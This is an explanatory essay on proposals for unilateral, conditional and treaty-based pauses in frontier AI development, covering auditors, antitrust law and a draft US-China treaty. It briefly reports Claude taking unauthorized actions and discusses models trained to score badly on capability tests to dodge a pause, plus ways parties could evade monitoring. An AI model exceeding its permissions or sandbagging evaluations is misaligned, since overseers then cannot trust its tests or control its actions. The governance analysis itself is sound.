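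The new leader may also be less careful. Alexander's fallback if no global pause happens, which he calls Plan C, relies on careful companies being ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies widen their lead now and pause among themselves when AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They then work on making one system safe, and release it just before careless rivals catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) supports Alexander on similar grounds. Monitoring and delays cost money and time, which only a company with a lead can afford, so if the leaders paused now, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post.)

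Finally, stopping early may use up a company's influence. A company that has already stopped can't offer to stop in exchange for a rival's pause, just as a country can't bargain with emissions cuts it has already made. The company may also have lost its lead by the time a pause would matter more. Alexander thinks demands for unilateral stopping make a global pause less likely.

### A pause that lapses if others do not follow

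Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier developer stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities, and then announce the pause. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries to adapt the definition to their teams. It would move staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. If the others did not pause, it would resume training.

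Irving's plan is a conditional commitment in which the company stops first and stays stopped only if others stop too. Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests had the same form. Anthropic's June offer instead requires others to stop before the company does.

Alexander thought a conditional promise was easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause, which seems obvious, since any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with others. Irving disagrees, because a company that has made such a promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. Its board must judge whether a rival's announcement is sincere and whether the experiments that the rival still runs break the deal, questions it wouldn't face if it simply decided to pause today.

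Irving's plan also has this problem, because after the company pauses, it must decide whether enough rivals have followed for it to stay stopped. While it is unsure, it stays paused, whereas a company that had offered to pause only if others did would keep training. However, investors would press the paused company to treat any doubt as a reason to resume.

A lone pause also avoids a legal difficulty, since antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to stop together, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

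Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome rests on what people do without one. But he doesn't think this settles what any particular company or employee should do. He expects reasonable calls to stop unilaterally to help even if no global pause follows, though he isn't sure. In his view, anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

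Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar case for countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. The next step would be to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

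### How long the lead is

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap with the US, and American AI companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

If American developers stopped completely for six weeks while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the pause would use up half of a three-month lead but only an eighth of a one-year lead.

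But a short lead also weakens Plan C, which depends on using that lead to work on safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a lead of a few months is too short to achieve this, and the US loses little by giving some of it up in pursuit of a deal. The lead is much more valuable if a few months of careful work might be enough, as Plan C assumes.

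How much a pause slows progress also depends on what it covers. In Lifland's model, delaying pretraining (the first stage of training) by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A company that stops a few large training runs but continues its research might therefore lose little of its lead and give the world little extra time.

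### Whether rivals would follow

The pauses of summer 2026 are poor tests of whether one company's pause leads others to pause, because each company was responding to its own accidents. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face breach. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold after those two weeks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation.

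Rival company heads quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, but he had only asked for their agreement and had not stopped anything himself. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had taken the opposite view two days earlier, and that neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea.

Anthropic has since taken a small step alone. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI research becomes automated would delay full automation by about two weeks. Whether competitors adopt the same rule will be a better test of their commitment than their endorsements were, but a 14-day wait gives up so little that they may feel little need to respond.

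Irving is hopeful partly because so few people have to agree. In an interview with Tom Reed in June, he put the number at fewer than ten, mostly company heads and national leaders, which is closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand people. But he also said that the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

China's response is harder to predict. A country that gives up part of a short lead shows more commitment than one that makes an offer nobody is likely to accept. Yet in 1985 American officials dismissed the Soviet test halt because the Soviet Union had finished its tests, and Chinese officials could similarly say that the country in front can rest without falling behind.

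### Whether a pause can be undone

A company will be more willing to pause first if it can easily start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear such a long stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that a pause probably means an "AI winter", a long period of little investment. On this view, AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investors who have lost confidence are hard to win back. The sums involved are certainly large. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios.

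This is mainly an objection to pausing together. If one company paused alone, much of the money would probably go to its rivals, and the industry would carry on. The company would risk losing its investors and researchers for good, so it matters that Irving would move staff instead of dismissing them. He told Reed that people have barely begun to learn what existing models can do, so a company could keep growing for years without training new ones. OpenAI's experience is encouraging but brief. After announcing its pause, it still expected to release new models soon and to delay only later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

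A company that pauses might also resume from a weaker position. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers this a blunder and prefers adjusting the speed of development to stopping it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, strongly favours having the option to slow down, but worries that progress could build up during a pause. If chips and methods keep improving while nobody trains large models, the first models after the restart may be much more capable than the last ones before it, and society will have had no chance to adapt in between. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

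### Whether building it is wrong in itself

Some of Alexander's critics would object to Plan C even if it had good odds. Buterin judges an action by what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The careful companies reason that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good side, so they should build it first. Buterin points out that people who want America to dominate AI argue much the same way. If every developer trusts its own intentions more than its rivals' and follows this reasoning, they will all race.

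Alexander replies that he thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, and that he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. Pace thinks these analogies leave out that the careful companies are building the dangerous thing themselves. He compares them to Mexican citizens who raise a militia to overthrow their government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards, and says a government that discovered both plots would arrest both groups.

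The right analogy depends partly on whether a careful company adds to the danger or only takes a place that another company would otherwise take. Chinese developers learn from American models, so a company that races to stay ahead also speeds up some of the rivals it fears. In that respect, the company is at least a little like Pace's militia.

Anyone who thinks building such AI is always wrong would reject Irving's plan as well, since it allows the company to resume. His argument and Alexander's both depend on the likely consequences.

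### The two offers compared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading developer values a joint pause at 100, mainly because it makes a disaster less likely, and carrying on as before at 0. If it pauses for three months and nobody follows, it loses 10 in sales and lead time. There is a 20 per cent chance that the others will follow a pause that has already begun, and a 5 per cent chance that they will accept if the developer keeps training and offers to stop when they do.

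Pausing first is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average, and the offer that waits is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. The comparison changes if a failed pause is more expensive:

| Cost of a pause nobody follows | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of pausing first | 12 | −4 | −60 |
| Average value of an offer that waits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of others following at which pausing first breaks even with waiting | 14% | 27% | 53% |

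Alexander's worry that a leader could lose its whole margin belongs in the right-hand column, and Irving's short pause is meant to keep the company in the left-hand column. An offer to pause only if others do never leaves the company worse off than before, but it usually achieves nothing.

Pausing first is also more vulnerable to deception. Suppose that, besides the 20 per cent chance that the others really stop, there is a 10 per cent chance that they pretend to. If they pretend, the company stays paused until it has lost its lead, which counts as a loss of 100. Any other failed pause counts as a loss of 10. Pausing first is then worth 20 − 10 − 7 = 3, less than the 5 from waiting. A company that waits can also be deceived, but only after its rivals have passed its checks.

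A fixed end date would limit the damage. Suppose the pause ended after three months unless the company could confirm that the others had stopped. The company would then lose 10 from a fake pause, as from any other failure, and pausing first would again be worth 12. But the company would also resume if its rivals had really stopped and could not prove it.

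## What a conditional pause among AI companies would need

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Companies would also have to agree on exactly what would stop and how each would know that the others had stopped.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed scheme dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed safety test at one frontier developer should lead all of them to pause. Their scheme has five steps:

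1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
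5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

The third step is a conditional commitment. Each developer stops because a rival's model has failed, and expects the rival to do the same for it. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer for itself |
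| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In "Coordinated Pausing" (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett say they think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they consider a mutual auditor the most promising compromise. Each developer would sign a contract with the same auditor instead of with its rivals. A developer could still break the contract, pay the penalty and keep training, so they suggest penalties large enough to make this prohibitive.

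Since 2023, developers have adopted much of the first step and parts of the second in their own safety policies, but none has publicly agreed to pause when a rival's model fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to acting as a mutual auditor. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it was the only organisation that Alaga and Schuett thought could do the job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The exercise assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave, and did not include an agreement to pause.

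### What stops, when, and for how long

A test makes a good trigger only if people can agree on the result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that a private version of the report acknowledged the figure could plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a pause had depended on that threshold, the companies involved could have argued for months about whether it had begun.

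Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related trigger, under which a company must halt if auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors will have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve. He compares the plan to braking only when the car is near the edge of a cliff. He would rather limit AI research now, for instance by capping the computing power companies use for it at 10 per cent of the end-of-2026 level, or by barring them from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such limits are easier to define than a safety judgement, but harder to agree on because they restrict a company even if its models are harmless.

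Alaga and Schuett propose that a pause stop training, deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. They don't specify which models count as similar, and they are less sure whether developers should also stop doing the research. If small experiments continue, progress can build up during the pause, as Carlsmith feared. But banning experiments would hamper safety work, because some methods of making models safer also make them more capable.

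Companies will disagree about when to lift a pause, because those whose models passed the tests will want to resume before the one whose model failed. They could vote, but a vote by competitors on when to restart production risks legal trouble, so Alaga and Schuett suggest leaving the decision to an auditor or regulator.

### What outsiders can check

Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. A company that rents its chips can't hide its total use from the data centre's owner. But the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, so an outsider can more easily tell that a data centre is busy than what its chips are doing.

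An auditor with access to a company's records can see which computing jobs ran, how long they took and how many chips they used. It can also check that the model it tested is the one the company releases. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 differed from the version OpenAI deployed. One solution is to compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model, which changes if anyone alters the model. The company that provides the computing power can then compare this fingerprint with that of the deployed model.

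Records can be incomplete, so it also helps to have people inside the companies. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators to verify that it was keeping its safety commitments and to report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. It also reported that Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

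On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). A month later, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the six team members' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

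METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Protecting that information is reasonable, but in a joint pause those developers would need to be convinced, and they would have to accept the auditor's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence.

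### The White House accord

Other companies have promised to let auditors in too. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

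| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

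The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). None of the five commitments limits training, so the auditors will have no pause to verify. They also have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord could still make a later pause easier, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could begin checking at once. But each company can hire a different auditor, and Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, so one auditor might confirm a pause on evidence that another would reject. It is also unsettled who should pay the auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will itself pay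 Accenture, though the company thinks money from a common pool or the government would be better. Finally, any auditor can vouch only for what it has been able to examine, which may not include a secret project on computers that the company rents elsewhere.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Competitors who agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise its price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, therefore prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains in a June 2026 article how this prohibition could apply to a pause among AI companies.

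Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might refuse to consider the companies' reasons for it.

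If a court did listen, it might still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because it asked the courts to overrule Congress's decision that competition was good for the public.

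Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

A company that pauses alone does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. But if companies pause jointly, a plaintiff would prove that they agreed, and on what terms, by pointing to the features that make the pause credible: a binding commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification, and penalties for cheating.

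Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The contracts also resemble the arrangement in a 1939 case, in which the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same demands from a cinema chain, knowing that it had made them to all the others. The Court did not require proof that the distributors had talked to each other.

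Even a public offer can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting collusion because its chief executive had used a conference call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. An AI company's offer to pause if its rivals do has the same form, though safety is a far better reason than raising coupon prices.

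*The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, describes a lawsuit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged pact to slow development. According to the commentary, the weakest part of the case is showing that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

### Guidance, exemption or statute

The antitrust agencies could explain what cooperation they would tolerate. By June 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favorable answer from either agency would not prevent private lawsuits.

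Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance and were still asking for it in mid-November. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

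Companies have meanwhile asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want more regulation and less antitrust law at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the auditing deadlines. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

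*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about threats. The bill could help one developer notify another about a dangerous model, as in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but it would not cover the pause that is supposed to follow.

According to Felstead, the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models pass certain thresholds. Companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a law or an exemption to work on safety. That is true of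 anything the company does alone, including a pause.

European competition law is no easier to satisfy. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes. Unlike the per se rule, Article 101 lets companies argue that an agreement's benefits justify it. But they must show that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and that the restrictions are indispensable. An agreement to slow technical progress would probably struggle to meet these conditions.

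### A model clause

Suppose that three companies could lawfully make a joint pause. Each normally uses 100 units of computing power a week for research and 400 to serve its customers. They might agree on these terms:

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Act | Each company cuts its research computing to 10 units a week, and may keep serving customers |
| Trigger | An auditor finds that any company's model can complete a secret set of AI research tasks without help |
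| Threshold | The clause binds nobody until all three have signed and the auditor has confirmed that it can monitor each of them |
| Checker | The same auditor, paid from a common fund, reads all three companies' computing records and reports each week only whether it can confirm that each has complied |
| Restart | The pause ends when the model passes a stricter safety test, or after 13 weeks, whichever comes first |
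| Exit | If the auditor cannot confirm one company's compliance two weeks running, the others may resume and divide its deposit. Otherwise a company must give 90 days' notice and cannot leave during a pause |

This is much more precise than any of the offers that AI companies have made, yet every term has a weakness.

A company could disguise research as work for customers. If only 5 per cent of the computing it reports as customer work is really research, it gains 20 units and can do three times as much research as the clause allows. The auditor therefore has to inspect the customer work too, which is commercially sensitive and much larger than the research.

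Companies could manipulate the trigger to avoid a pause or to cause one. A company may train its model to do badly on the test and so avoid a pause. One that is behind may want a pause so it can catch up, and could train its model on similar tasks until its score triggers one. Alaga and Schuett warn that the leader could also trigger a pause dishonestly, to hold back its competitors. Honest errors could also cause unnecessary pauses. If each of three companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them stops all three is 27 per cent.

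The auditor will sometimes fail to confirm that an honest company has complied, perhaps because some records are missing. Suppose this happens 2 per cent of the time, independently for each company and week. Over 13 weeks the auditor makes 39 checks on three companies, so the chance of at least one failure is about 55 per cent. If a single failure released the other companies from their commitments, most pauses would end this way even if every company complied. Requiring two failures in a row reduces the risk to between 1 and 2 per cent, but gives a company that cheats an extra week before the others may respond.

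The 13-week limit keeps a company from being stuck in the pause, but it also lets all three wait out the pause without fixing the model that caused it. The agreement could let a regulator extend the pause, but the companies might then be less willing to sign.

A company that expects a few extra weeks of research to give it a permanent lead may break the pause even if it is very likely to be caught and would forfeit the largest deposit it could afford.

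The clause also doesn't cover a fourth company. The three could add a right to resume if an outsider came close to overtaking them, but their auditor has no access to the outsider's records and would have to guess how close it was. Congress could require an American company to join, but for a Chinese company, the three would need their government to reach an agreement with Beijing.

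## Conditional limits on AI between states

Companies cannot bind developers in another country, so a limit that covers both American and Chinese AI needs both governments to agree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted an agreement the two could sign in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft aims to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

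### A draft treaty

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Nobody has to approve the run |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | No member may allow it |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft treaty would stop frontier training. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train them much further. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

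Members would have to move every sizeable group of AI chips to a registered site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. This would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun computing jobs to check whether the owner had described them truthfully. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Under the companies' offers to pause, by contrast, a developer that is unsure about its rivals keeps training.

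An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto its decisions. The council could order up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. The United States once sought the same number from the Soviet Union. But both countries would have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the monitoring data and leaving them free to use their own intelligence services.

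Under the draft, countries that stay out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but the draft goes much further by letting members impose sanctions on a country that seems to be building superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

Leaving the treaty is almost as hard as staying out of it. A member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. If the United States caught China cheating and wanted to withdraw and resume training, it would first have to give up its own chips. The treaty is conditional when countries join, but it has no ordinary escape clause afterwards.

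The draft also has no entry-into-force clause. Several deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect, but no article specifies whose ratification brings it into force. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the treaty. The two governments would start with a joint declaration, move on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and then test inspection methods while they negotiated limits. At each step, each government could see how the other behaves before either gives up much.

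### A deal first, or limits at home first

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, has worked out two sequences. *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario, recommends starting with an international deal called Plan A. The United States and China declare their computing power, pause new training and negotiate for a long time, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Training then resumes under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

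Such a deal could be dangerous if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that chips and forbidden software techniques would pile up while the deal lasted, and a country that broke it could use them all at once. Someone who thinks the race will almost certainly end in catastrophe loses little by accepting this risk, but for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, a failed deal might be much worse than none.

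Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's AI computing. For example, the United States might put its data centres in Mongolia and fit them with chips that stop working unless China keeps sending them an encrypted signal. Each country would then risk losing its computing power if it broke the agreement.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' open letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project considers starting with domestic limits instead. The US government could order a short pause, then require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. If China adopted similar rules, the two countries' limits could grow into an international agreement. If China sped up, the United States would loosen its limits.

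| Proposal | Does the US limit itself first? | If China agrees | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | No | Both stop frontier training | No treaty limit takes effect |
| Plan A | No | Both pause, then advance under one ceiling | The US develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China |
| Limits at home first | Yes | National rules grow into a joint agreement | The US keeps its limits while its lead lasts |
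| Lifland's pause, then talks | Yes | Both accept a negotiated slowdown | The same fallback as under Plan A |

In that fallback, which Lifland calls Plan B, the United States would also try to slow China down.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Limits at home could therefore gain about a year, whereas a deal might gain decades. If the United States started with limits at home, it could still bargain by threatening to lift them.

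### What to measure

A reciprocal limit needs a measure that both governments can check. The proposals use four.

| Measure | What inspectors would count | How a party could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Operations in each training run | Better algorithms, or runs split between sites |
| Chips held | Chips at registered sites | Hidden or more efficient chips |
| Time between generations | Months before a company uses a new model for AI research | Models it never discloses |
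| Tested capability | Scores on agreed tests | Models trained to do badly on them |

A cap on training runs is the same number for every state, like a common carbon price, while a limit on chips is more like an emissions quota. Equal quotas would require the United States to give up most of its chips. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have strong reason to reject it.

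But a fixed cap on training weakens quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep off the register, need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and a week to perform 10²². This is why the draft also restricts research, although research is much harder to inspect than chips. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 of them.

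Hidden chips are the other weakness. According to *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s and hid the other 1.5 per cent, those 150,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two hours, so tracing chips would not by itself enforce the draft's cap. The hidden chips would still be far fewer than those in open use, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

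Waiting periods hold up better as algorithms improve, because they slow progress most when AI is speeding up research the most. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. To check compliance, though, inspectors must see how a company uses its own models. American companies have only begun to give that access to American evaluators, and would be far more reluctant to give it to Chinese ones.

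Tested capability comes closest to what governments care about, but they can measure it only after a company has trained the model and only if someone submits it for testing.

A cap on training runs therefore seems the best condition for a first promise between rivals, provided the cap falls on a fixed schedule as algorithms improve. Inspectors could also enforce it fairly simply, by limiting data centres to slow cables between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than answering customers' questions does, so a data centre with slow cables could still answer questions but could hardly train models. Capability tests are more useful for deciding when to relax the cap.

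### Who has to join

Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier, so a treaty could simply name them both, and each would then have a veto. A threshold based on computing power looks more neutral. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. That leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. On these figures, the following groups could bring a treaty into force:

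| Share of computing required | US alone | US and everyone except China | US and China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 88% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No |

Even a threshold of 80 per cent could be met without the holdout that matters most. Only a threshold between 85 and 90 per cent requires both countries to join without letting the rest jointly block the agreement, and that range is too narrow for such uncertain figures. The survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American. Naming the two countries as required members is simpler and has the same effect.

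The chip supply chain complicates this. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those chips. Naming the Netherlands in the treaty too would give the Dutch a veto for little benefit, since they could join later or restrict exports under their own law. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

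A treaty can start with two members but needs more to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. Members would then have to get other countries to join by refusing to sell them chips, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade ban.

### Where the two governments stand

At a meeting in Washington on 25 September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

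Trump and Xi did not agree on any limits on AI at their summit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

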